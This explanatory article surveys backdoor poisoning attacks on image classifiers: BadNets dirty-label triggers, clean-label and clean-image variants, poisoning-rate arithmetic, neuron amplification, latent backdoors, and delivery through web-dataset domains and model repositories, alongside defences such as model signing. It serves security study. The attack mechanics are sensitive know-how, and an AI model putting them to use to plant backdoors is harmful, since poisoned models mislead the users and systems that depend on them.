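# Backdoor Attacks on Convolutional Networks: Dirty-Label Poisoning and the First Clean-Label Image Attack

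## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and who could plant one?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but it assigns any picture containing a particular pattern, called the trigger, to a target class that the attacker chose in advance. A trigger can be a few bright pixels in one corner or a sticker on a road sign. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors by adding a trigger to some training images and changing their labels, a method now known as the dirty-label attack. In 2018, Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry presented the first clean-label backdoor attack on images, in which every poisoned picture kept its correct label.

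### How a convolutional network classifies an image

A computer stores a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. A convolutional network passes those numbers through a series of layers to produce one score per class. The first layer contains filters, which are small blocks of adjustable weights. Stanford CS231n's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, give the example of a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels across three colours, which has 75 weights plus one constant. The network slides the filter across the picture, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The result is a map of how strongly each part of the picture matches the filter's pattern.

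Twelve filters give twelve maps. The next layer sets negative values to zero, and a pooling layer then shrinks each map from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16. A final layer combines the remaining numbers into ten scores, one per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Practical networks stack many such layers. Filters in the first layer come to respond to edges and blotches of colour, and filters in later layers to larger patterns, such as wheels. Such filters can easily detect a small, sharp pattern in a corner, and nothing in the design separates patterns that belong to an object from patterns that somebody added.

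The weights come from training on labelled pictures. A loss function measures how badly the network does on each one. With the common cross-entropy loss, the value for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the picture's label: about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%. Training searches for the weights θ that make the average loss over all n training pictures as small as possible. That average is

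$$J(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here $\ell_1(\theta)$ is the loss on the first picture and its label when the network has weights θ, $\ell_2(\theta)$ the loss on the second, and so on. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random batch of pictures, nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and repeats. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019), the later version of the 2018 work, used 100,000 such steps with batches of 50. Pictures that the network currently gets wrong have the most influence on each step.

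The loss depends only on pairs of pictures and labels. If a few hundred pictures with a black-and-white square in the corner are all labeled "bird", weights that link the square to "bird" can lower the loss, and ordinary training may find them without the attacker changing the training algorithm.

Research on backdoors often uses two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including birds, dogs, trucks and aeroplanes. Of these, 50,000 are training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 are test images, 1,000 per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Both datasets are small and easy by current standards, but researchers still use them heavily. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and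 colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while the much harder ImageNet-1K appeared in only about 20% of the papers. They doubt that results on such simple data carry over to real deployments.

### Measuring a backdoor

A working backdoor has to do two things, and each has its own measure. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class once the attacker adds the trigger. Tsipras and colleagues define it as a conditional probability, which in shorter notation is

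$$\text{attack success rate} = P\big(F(x^{+}) = t \,\big|\, c \neq t\big)$$

Here $F$ is the trained network, $x^{+}$ is a test image with the trigger on it, $c$ is the image's true class and $t$ is the target class. The condition on the right excludes images that already belong to the target class, because assigning them to that class is correct and isn't evidence of a backdoor. If they were included, a perfectly accurate network with no backdoor would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Excluding them leaves 9,000 test images. If the network assigns 8,100 of these to the target class when they carry the trigger, the attack success rate is 90%.

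The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has poisoned, but authors divide by different totals. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define one rate as a share of the whole training set and another as a share of a single class. For CIFAR-10, the two differ by a factor of ten when the attacker poisons images within one class, so 300 poisoned images are 6% of the class but 0.6% of the training set. Tsipras and colleagues report their results by class, at 0.4%, 1.5%, 6%, 25% and 100%, which correspond to 20, 75, 300, 1,250 and 5,000 images. If the 6% were a share of the whole training set, it would correspond to 3,000 images.

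*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses yet another denominator, the number of images outside the target class. Its poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10 therefore means 225 of 45,000 images, or 0.45% of the full training set. Bare percentages are hard to compare across papers, so the number of poisoned images is the safer figure.

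### Backdoors, adversarial examples and other poisoning

Attackers can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. They add a small, computed change, called an adversarial perturbation, to an ordinary image so that a trained network misclassifies it. The resulting image is called an adversarial example. The attacker keeps the change within a perturbation bound, written ε, so that a person hardly notices it. An attacker without access to the victim's network can compute the perturbation on a separate network, called a surrogate model, because perturbations that fool one network often fool others.

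Adversarial examples are made after training, so the attacker has to find a pattern that already fools the network. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first and the network learns to respond to it. Gu and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. Earlier researchers had to compute special sticker patterns to fool a normally trained network, but a backdoor works with whatever sticker the attacker chooses, including an inconspicuous one. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain possible even if networks can be protected against adversarial examples, because classifiers are meant to respond to particular features of an image.

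Backdoors are a type of poisoning attack, meaning an attack that interferes with training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies poisoning attacks by purpose in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Availability poisoning makes the model perform worse overall. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker selected beforehand, and those inputs need no alteration at test time. Backdoor poisoning works on any image to which the attacker can add the trigger, but the attacker must tamper with both the training data and the test image. NIST lists backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need both steps.

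The difference in purpose also determines how easily the victim can notice the attack. Availability poisoning aims to lower performance, so it usually shows up in routine performance figures. Gu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier attack on collaborative training, which poisoned 10% of the data and made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time. They argue that anyone who tested the model on held-out images would see the failure and refuse to use it.

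### Why a clean validation set does not reveal a backdoor

Users normally guard against a bad model by testing it on validation images that were not used in training. Gu and colleagues include this check in their account of the attack. The user sets a minimum accuracy, perhaps based on a simpler model trained in-house or on a contract with the supplier, and rejects any network that falls below it. The attacker does not have the user's validation images but does not need them, because most of the training data is unpoisoned and the network also learns the real task.

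Validation images without the trigger measure only clean accuracy. Two networks that each classify 92% of 10,000 clean images correctly get the same validation score, even if one of them also classifies every image with a certain corner pattern as "bird". A larger clean set would only estimate clean accuracy more precisely. To measure the attack success rate, the user would need the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret. The user could also inspect the training data or the network's internal workings, but would have to be looking for a backdoor to do so.

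### Two attackers

In Gu and colleagues' account, the attacker controls the whole training process. Training was expensive, so a user might outsource it by sending the network's design and the training data to a cloud provider, which would return trained weights. Or the user might download a trained network from a public repository and adapt it to a new task. In both cases the attacker may add poisoned images, choose any labels, change the learning rate or set weights by hand. The main restriction is the network's design. The simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but a user who specified the architecture would notice the extra part. The attacker therefore has to fit the trigger detector into the weights of the network the user asked for.

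The other attacker can only contribute data, while somebody else collects the training set, chooses the settings and runs the training. Guo and colleagues call this partial control, as opposed to full control, and note that the contributor may or may not be able to influence the labels. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "model-supply" and "poisoning-based" attacks. Both attackers remain standard assumptions. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) considers both a poisoned dataset on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face and training by an untrustworthy contractor. *SCR* (2026) assumes a malicious contributor who alters some images, and labels if the attack requires it, but has no control over the model or its training.

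Tsipras and colleagues generally assume that an attacker who controls only the training data still knows the victim's architecture and training procedure. They consider this realistic because most developers use the same standard ones. They also test a weaker attacker who has to work with a different architecture and different data.

An outsider could get pictures into somebody else's training set passively, by leaving corrupted files on the web for automated collectors to find, or actively, by sending them straight to a service that gathers user data (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, 2020). Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a more reliable method. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses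 belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, and whoever buys such a domain decides what later users download. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for $60. They knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset at the time.

### What each attack changes

An attacker may also supply the labels. Companies often pay outside firms to label their images, and *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) shows that a dishonest labeller can plant a backdoor without altering the images. The labeller finds a visual feature that some of the images already share and labels those images as the target class, so that the feature becomes the trigger.

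| Attack | Does the training image change? | Does its label change? | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Yes, it gains the trigger | Yes, to the target class | An outside trainer, or a contributor of labelled images |
| Clean-label | Yes, it gains the trigger, often with other small changes | No | A contributor whose images someone else labels or checks |
| Clean-image | No | Yes, to the target class | An outside labeller |

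An attacker with full control has little reason to keep the labels correct. Nobody else inspects the training data, and Guo and colleagues judge dirty-label attacks far more efficient. A clean-label attack suits a contributor who expects someone to inspect the data, since a dog labelled "bird" is easy to spot. But it limits the attacker to pictures of the target class, whereas a dirty-label attack can use pictures from any other class. On CIFAR-10, a clean-label attacker can therefore use at most 5,000 of the existing images, a tenth of the training set.

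Definitions of "clean-label" vary. NIST uses the term for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels, while Tsipras and colleagues require every poisoned image to appear correctly labelled to a person, a property they call label-consistency. The two definitions usually agree, but an attack using the expired domains can meet only NIST's. The captions in the list are fixed, so the buyer of a domain cannot change them, but the buyer can choose a domain whose pictures have the caption "bird" and serve pictures of dogs with a trigger instead. This is in effect a dirty-label attack, because the pictures are now mislabelled even though the attacker did not change the labels. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks on uncurated data do not need to escape human notice, because nobody checks the data. Correct labels are therefore useful to an attacker mainly where a person or a filter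 examines the data, or where labelling takes place after the attacker has handed over the image.

The trigger in a clean-image attack occurs naturally in some training pictures, so it can also occur in clean validation pictures, which the network may then misclassify without any action by the attacker. Xu and colleagues found that earlier methods often reduced clean accuracy by more than 8%, averaged over six datasets, before the attack success rate passed 50%. A user who monitors accuracy could well notice such a drop. Xu and colleagues' own method searches for a feature that interferes less with the real task. On CIFAR-10, it reached an attack success rate of 97.9% with those 225 relabelled images, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1%.

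## How does the dirty-label attack work, and what did its first tests show?

Gu and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning the training data and sometimes also adjusting the training settings, without changing the networks' design. They called a backdoored network a BadNet and tested the attack on handwritten digits, American traffic signs, and, after a further round of training, Swedish traffic signs.

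### Poisoning the training set

The attacker begins by choosing a trigger and a rule for the false labels. The next step is to pick a fraction $p$ of the $n$ training images at random, copy them, add the trigger to each copy and label it according to the rule. The copies join the training set, and the originals stay in it with their correct labels. The attacker then trains the user's network on the enlarged set. If $\ell(x, c)$ is the loss on image $x$ with label $c$, training now tries to minimise

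$$\frac{1}{n + pn}\left(\sum_{\text{originals}} \ell(x, c) + \sum_{\text{copies}} \ell(x^{+}, r(c))\right)$$

As before, $x^{+}$ is an image with the trigger on it, $c$ is its true class, and $r(c)$ is the false label the rule gives that class. The first sum trains the network on the real task, and the second trains it on the backdoor. A picture of a 7 labelled "7" and its copy labelled "8" differ only in the trigger, so the network can fit both only if the trigger changes its output.

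Gu and colleagues used three labelling rules. In the single-target attack, the attacker adds the trigger to copies of images from one class and gives them all the same false label, such as labelling every triggered 1 as a 5. In the all-to-all attack, the attacker raises each triggered digit's label by one, so a 3 is labelled 4 and a 9 is presumably labelled 0. In the random-target attack, the attacker gives each copy a random wrong label, because the aim is only to make the network fail.

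Later descriptions often simplify the attack. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes BadNets as stamping the trigger on a random subset of the training images, whatever their class, and relabeling them all as one target class. That is the usual form of the dirty-label attack today, but Gu and colleagues did not test it. Their single-target results cover triggered images from one source class, whereas the attack success rate in later work covers triggered images from every class except the target.

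In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the batch size before the training error would converge. An outside trainer can make these changes, but someone who only contributes data can't. Gu and colleagues do not report how many of the attacks needed them, or what would have happened without them. Their results are therefore better evidence of what an outside trainer can do than of what a data contributor can do.

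### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST and a small, standard network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The triggers were a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. The dark corner also made the trigger unusually easy for the network to learn.

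A network of the same design trained on unpoisoned data misclassified 0.5% of the test digits. For the single-pixel trigger, Gu and colleagues trained a separate BadNet for each of the 90 pairs of source and target digits. The 2019 journal version of their paper reports that these networks had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67% on clean images, so a user testing on clean digits would have had no reason to reject any of them.

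On triggered images, an error means that the network did not give the attacker's label. The highest error rate in the 90 attacks was 0.09%, for the attack meant to make the network label 1s as 5s. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 images of the digit 1, so if the rate refers to those images, the attack failed on one image.

The all-to-all attack requires more of the network than producing one fixed answer, because the network must still recognise the digit and then output the next one. Gu and colleagues compare this to having two classifiers, one of them with shifted labels, and a third network that detects the trigger and selects between their outputs, all within the weights of one ordinary network.

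It worked almost as well. The average error on triggered images was 0.56%. On clean images it was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest network. Many of the failures on triggered images may be digits that the network misreads anyway. The digit 9, for instance, had the highest error rate, 0.99% both with and without the trigger. But the backdoor seemed to make some digits harder to read, such as the digit 2, where errors rose from 0.29% to 0.78% when the trigger was present.

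Gu and colleagues also tested poisoning 10%, 33% and 50% of the images. A larger share lowered the error rate on triggered images and raised it on clean ones, but both rates stayed at around 1% or less. Even the smallest share amounts to between 6,000 and 6,700 images on MNIST, depending on whether the total includes the poisoned copies, and later experiments needed far fewer.

### American traffic signs

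Unlike MNIST digits, traffic signs in photographs vary in size and position, so a classifier has to find them before it can identify them. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a detection system made up of three networks. The first is a convolutional network that extracts features from the photograph, the second uses those features to propose regions that may contain a sign, and the third classifies each region. The dataset contained 8,612 images of American signs, with a box marking the position of each sign. Gu and colleagues sorted the signs into three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs.

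Gu and colleagues tried three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat near the bottom of the sign. They used the bounding boxes in the dataset to place the trigger automatically and scale it to the size of the sign, but they could not tilt it to match the sign's angle. They do not report how many images they poisoned.

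In the single-target attack, stop signs with the trigger were to become speed-limit signs. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Measure | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
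| Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three triggers worked on more than 90% of stop signs, so the attack did not depend on one particular picture. The loss of clean accuracy varied more. Gu and colleagues put it at less than 1%, which is true for the yellow square and the flower, but the network with the bomb trigger lost 2.9 percentage points overall and 12 points on speed-limit signs, the target class. Checking each class separately would give a user reason to question that network, which they might well accept if they looked only at the average.

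A sticker can also confuse a network that has no backdoor by covering part of the sign. In the random-target experiment, the honest network's accuracy fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on signs with the yellow square, and it still recognised 81.3% of the stop signs. Covering part of the sign therefore explains only a small part of the 90.3% success rate in the single-target attack.

The random-target BadNet classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly but only 1.3% of triggered ones. Random guessing among the three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the BadNet must still have recognised the triggered signs well enough to avoid the right answer. In training, each triggered sign had one of the two wrong labels at random, so the network could learn to rule out the correct label but not to predict which wrong one would appear.

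### The Post-it note

In all these tests, Gu and colleagues added the trigger to the image digitally. They also tested a physical trigger by sticking a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographing it. The BadNet classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The photograph shows that a backdoor learned from pasted squares can respond to a real piece of paper photographed in real light. This was uncertain beforehand because the pasted triggers had no shadows and did not follow the angle of the sign. But one success is weak evidence of how often the attack would work, since even a trigger that usually fails can succeed once. The 95% is the score the network gave its answer for this one picture, not the attack's success rate.

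Gu and colleagues do not report testing a photograph of the same sign without the note. The network might have misread the sign anyway, though its 87.8% accuracy on clean stop signs makes this unlikely. The experiment also used a still photograph. A moving car's camera would capture the sign from many distances and angles, and the car might combine several images before acting. Later researchers, including Yao and colleagues, ran more tests with physical triggers.

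### Inside the networks

Gu and colleagues then looked for the part of each network that detects the trigger. They displayed the first-layer filters of the MNIST networks as small pictures and found some that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, in both the single-pixel and the pattern BadNets. A dedicated filter is a natural solution when the trigger always has the same size, brightness and position, because one small filter can match it directly.

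They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. They attribute this to the signs, and therefore the stickers, appearing at many sizes and angles, so no single small filter can match the trigger every time. The network may instead build up its detector over several layers, as it does for other large patterns.

The trigger was easier to find deeper in the network. Gu and colleagues compared the average outputs of the last convolutional layer on clean images and on triggered images. Three groups of neurons responded only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved much the same in both cases. Because these are averages, neurons in the three groups may still respond to an occasional clean image.

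This kind of comparison also cannot show that the neurons cause the wrong answers. One way to test this is to change the neurons and see whether the network's behaviour changes, as Gu and colleagues did in their last experiment.

### From American to Swedish signs

Adapting a downloaded network to a new task is called transfer learning. In image recognition, the user often keeps the convolutional layers, which already detect useful shapes, and retrains only the fully connected layers. This takes much less data and computing power than training the whole network.

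Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads a BadNet trained on American traffic signs and turns it into a classifier for Swedish ones. The Swedish dataset has five classes instead of three, so the user enlarges the output layer. The user retrains all the fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The attacker has no part in the retraining and never sees the Swedish data.

Gu and colleagues counted the attack as successful here if the trigger only made the Swedish network less accurate, because the user discards the layers that linked the trigger to a particular label. The network derived from the backdoored American one classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network derived from an American one without the backdoor. With the trigger, the first network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the second's fell only to 70.2%.

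The backdoored network lost 13.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the honestly trained network lost 2.5. The difference of 10.8 points is a reasonable estimate of the backdoor's effect, which varied greatly between classes. On mandatory-instruction signs, the backdoored network lost 22.3 points and the honestly trained network lost 4.8. On warning signs, the backdoored network lost 22.6 points, but the honestly trained network lost 17.3, so most of the loss there may have come from the sticker covering part of the sign.

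The three groups of neurons that detected the trigger on American signs also responded to it on Swedish ones. Gu and colleagues do not explain in detail how this lowers accuracy, but a plausible explanation is that the new layers start with random weights, and training barely changes a weight if the neuron feeding it is almost always inactive. Clean Swedish signs rarely activate the trigger neurons, so the weights those neurons feed stay close to random. When the trigger appears later, strong signals pass through these weights and push the class scores in more or less arbitrary directions.

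### Amplifying the backdoor

If those neurons carry the backdoor, stronger signals from them should do more damage. Gu and colleagues tested this by amplifying the neurons before the user downloaded the network. The output of such a neuron is the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs $a$ plus a constant $b$, called the bias. As Gu and colleagues describe it in the journal version, the attacker multiplies the input weights $w$ and the bias by a factor $k$. Since $k$ is positive, this multiplies the neuron's output by $k$ as well:

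$$\max(0,\; k\,w \cdot a + k\,b) = k \max(0,\; w \cdot a + b)$$

The user then retrained the amplified network on clean Swedish signs as before. The table shows its accuracy in per cent for each value of $k$, and the gap in percentage points.

| Network | Clean signs | Triggered signs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| BadNet, k = 1 (no amplification) | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
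| BadNet, k = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| BadNet, k = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| BadNet, k = 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| BadNet, k = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| BadNet, k = 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| BadNet, k = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Accuracy on triggered signs fell steadily, which is good evidence that these neurons carry the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, so the neurons must respond to some clean Swedish signs as well. If they had been completely inactive on clean images, multiplying their output by $k$ would have changed nothing there. The attacker gets most of the benefit at low values of $k$. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 widens the gap between the two accuracies by 8.3 points, while raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 7.0 more and lowers clean accuracy by 11.9 points.

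The abstract of the BadNets paper reports that accuracy on Swedish signs drops by an average of 25% when the trigger is present. The text of the paper links this figure to $k$ = 20, and it matches the gap between two networks tested on triggered signs. The network without a backdoor scored 70.2% and the amplified BadNet 45.1%, a difference of 25.1 points. Compared with its own accuracy on clean signs, the amplified BadNet lost 23.2 points. Transfer without amplification does not account for the 25%, since the table shows that the unamplified network lost 13.3 points (74.9 − 61.6).

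Gu and colleagues say that this amplification lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but their results for $k$ = 20 show a larger drop. On clean signs, that network was 4.4 points less accurate than the honest one and 6.6 points less accurate than the unamplified BadNet. The results for $k$ = 10 are closer to the reported 3% and 25% drops if both are measured from the unamplified BadNet's accuracy on clean signs. Accuracy was 3.6 points below that baseline on clean signs and 25.2 points below it on triggered signs. On either reading, the 25% drop depends on amplification.

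A user who adapts a downloaded network might still not notice a loss of a few points, because they have no clean version to compare it with. The larger values of $k$ would be riskier for the attacker.

Yao and colleagues argue that transfer learning completely disrupts ordinary backdoors, because these link the trigger to the output layer, which the user replaces. The Swedish experiment only partly supports this. The attacker can no longer choose the network's answer, but the network still detects the trigger and makes errors because of it.

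Yao and colleagues designed a "latent backdoor" to also preserve the attacker's choice of target. The attacker trains the original network on images of a target class that it does not yet recognise, such as the face of a particular politician. The attacker then computes a trigger and adjusts the weights until any image with that trigger produces the same features in an inner layer as the politician's face, and finally removes the politician from the list of outputs. If a user later adapts the network to recognise politicians, ordinary training links those features to the politician's name, and the network starts to identify images with the trigger as that politician.

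The attack depends on the user leaving the relevant layers unchanged. Of four defences Yao and colleagues tested, only retraining more layers disrupted the backdoor, and this could reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker also can't freely choose the trigger's colours and pattern, because they are calculated.

### Where users get trained networks

An attack through a downloaded network works only if somebody downloads the attacker's version. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of trained networks, which listed 39 models. A typical entry linked to the weights file and gave its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Altering the file changes its hash, so a user can detect tampering by computing the hash of the downloaded file and comparing it with the listed one.

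Gu and colleagues identified several ways an attacker could get a backdoored model to users. The list was a wiki, so an attacker could add a backdoored model or redirect an existing link. An attacker could also break into the server that stored the file, or replace the file on its way to the user if the connection was unencrypted. Comparing hashes would expose a file replaced in transit, but not a new entry for which the attacker had supplied a matching hash.

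Few users seemed to compare hashes. By the time of the journal version, Gu and colleagues found that 20 of the 27 models with a description page listed no hash. The official download script did check hashes, but it failed on 22 of the 27. The hash of one popular model, Network in Network, did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash.

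They found a different fault in Keras, a widely used library that downloads trained networks automatically. Its download function accepted a hash but did not check it. When they replaced the correct hash with a row of zeros, Keras still downloaded and loaded the model. They reported the bug. According to the current documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.keras.utils.get_file*, the function verifies the file if the user supplies a hash.

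Gu and colleagues recommended that repositories adopt digital signatures, which were already common for ordinary software. The publisher signs the model with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A common standard for signing models took several more years. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented one on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. One signature covers a list of hashes for all the files in a model, including its weights and settings. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the standard to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing data and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload.

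Signatures protect against an attacker who swaps an honest model for a BadNet, but not against a publisher who trained the BadNet or unknowingly used poisoned data, because the publisher's signature would still be valid. For those cases, Gu and colleagues called for ways to detect backdoors in the networks themselves, such as looking for parts of a network that never become active during validation.

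The number of available models has grown greatly, and Hugging Face, now the main public repository, holds more than two million, according to Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. They traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe and found 3,757 of them in the code of at least one public project. They also searched 1,156 program files for patterns in how developers use these models, and none of the patterns included checking where a model came from.

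These figures show how freely unsafe models circulate, but not how many contain BadNets-style backdoors. The database flags models with altered architectures and files that can run harmful code when opened. A BadNet can have an ordinary file format and exactly the architecture the user expects. Only its weight values differ, so a scan for harmful code or an altered architecture would not find the backdoor.

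## How many relabelled images does it take, and why so few?

The smallest share of MNIST that Gu and colleagues tried poisoning was at least 6,000 digits. An attacker who runs the training can add that many, but someone contributing to another person's dataset may not be able to. Later researchers planted dirty-label backdoors with fewer than 100 images, and in some cases with only five, but in one recent comparison the BadNets attack needed thousands. The trigger and the victim's training method probably account for much of that difference.

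### An attacker who can only add data

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a much weaker attacker than Gu and colleagues did. This attacker does not know the network's design, has not seen the training data and can only add a few images with false labels. One example is an employee who helps collect photographs for a company's face-recognition door.

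The experiments used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues trained DeepID, a nine-layer convolutional network, from scratch on these faces. Without poisoning, it identified 97.83% of test images correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 85%, which is stricter than requiring only that the target score highest.

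Their smallest attack needed five images. They took a photograph of one person, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled them all as a different person, the target. In each of ten trials, the network then classified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies as the target. But this backdoor works only for near-copies of that one photograph.

A trigger that works on any face needs more images. Chen and colleagues made one by blending a pattern $q$ into the whole photograph $x$:

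$$x^{+} = m\,q + (1 - m)\,x$$

The blend ratio $m$ controls how visible the pattern is. At $m$ = 0.2, each pixel is 20% pattern and 80% face. The attacker can use a low ratio in the training images, where somebody might notice the pattern, and a higher one at test time. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random pixels as patterns. The table shows some of their attack success rates, in per cent, as the number of poisoned images varies across four values.

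| Pattern | Blend in training | Blend at test | 115 images | 230 images | 577 images | 1,154 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.3 | 48.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.0 | 91.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 44.9 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 14.2 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.7 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

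With 115 poisoned images, the success rate ranged from 1.8% to 97.4%, so even this one network has no single minimum number of images. A stronger trigger at test time could make up for a shortage of poisoned images. With the random pattern blended at 0.2 in both training and testing, using ten times as many images raised the success rate from 53.7% to 93.2%. Keeping 115 images but raising the test blend to 0.5 gave a slightly higher rate. Training on a fainter random pattern also made the network more sensitive to a faint one. With 1,154 images and a test blend of 0.1, the success rate was 44.9% after training at 0.1, but only 14.2% after training at 0.2.

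Clean accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original 97.83%. The largest drop, to 95.59%, came with 1,154 images and the faintest Hello Kitty pattern. Those images look almost like ordinary mislabelled faces, so the network may have learned some of the wrong names along with the pattern.

Someone standing in front of a camera can't blend a cartoon into the whole picture but can wear glasses, so Chen and colleagues pasted glasses onto the training faces. With medium-sized glasses, 57 of these images gave a success rate of around 90% for either purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses. Other designs did not trigger the backdoor.

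Chen and colleagues then made the glasses faint in the training images, at a blend ratio of 0.2, and solid at test time. With medium-sized sunglasses, 57 images still gave an attack success rate over 90%. Reading glasses did much worse. Large frames reached 7.25% with 57 images, and medium frames reached 22.13% with 115. With 577 images, every pair tested passed 90%. They suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

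Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on real people, more thoroughly than Gu and colleagues had with their single photograph of a Post-it note. They photographed five friends in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses, from five angles with each pair. In each test, the poisoned images were 20 photographs of four of the friends plus up to 180 digitally edited faces, and the test images were the five photographs of the remaining friend. The attack needed both kinds of poisoned image. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work on all five photographs of two friends, but even 200 were not enough for the other three. With the reading glasses, 80 were enough for it to work on at least one photograph of every friend. A physical backdoor is therefore feasible with a few dozen images, but its reliability depends on who wears the glasses and on the camera angle.

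### What 57 images amount to

Some people had far more images than others, so Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person in each pass through the data, or 115,470 in total. Their poison counts match round percentages of that total: 57 is 0.05%, 115 is 0.1% and 1,154 is 1%. Measuring the 57 images against all 600,000 gives only about 0.01%, which understates the dose.

The number of classes matters as well. With 1,283 people in the dataset, the average person has fewer than 500 images, so 57 added images would make up about a tenth of an average target class. In CIFAR-10, a tenth of a class is 500 images. The experiment shows that poisoning a very small share of a large dataset can be enough, but the trigger still appeared in a sizeable share of the training images labelled as the target person.

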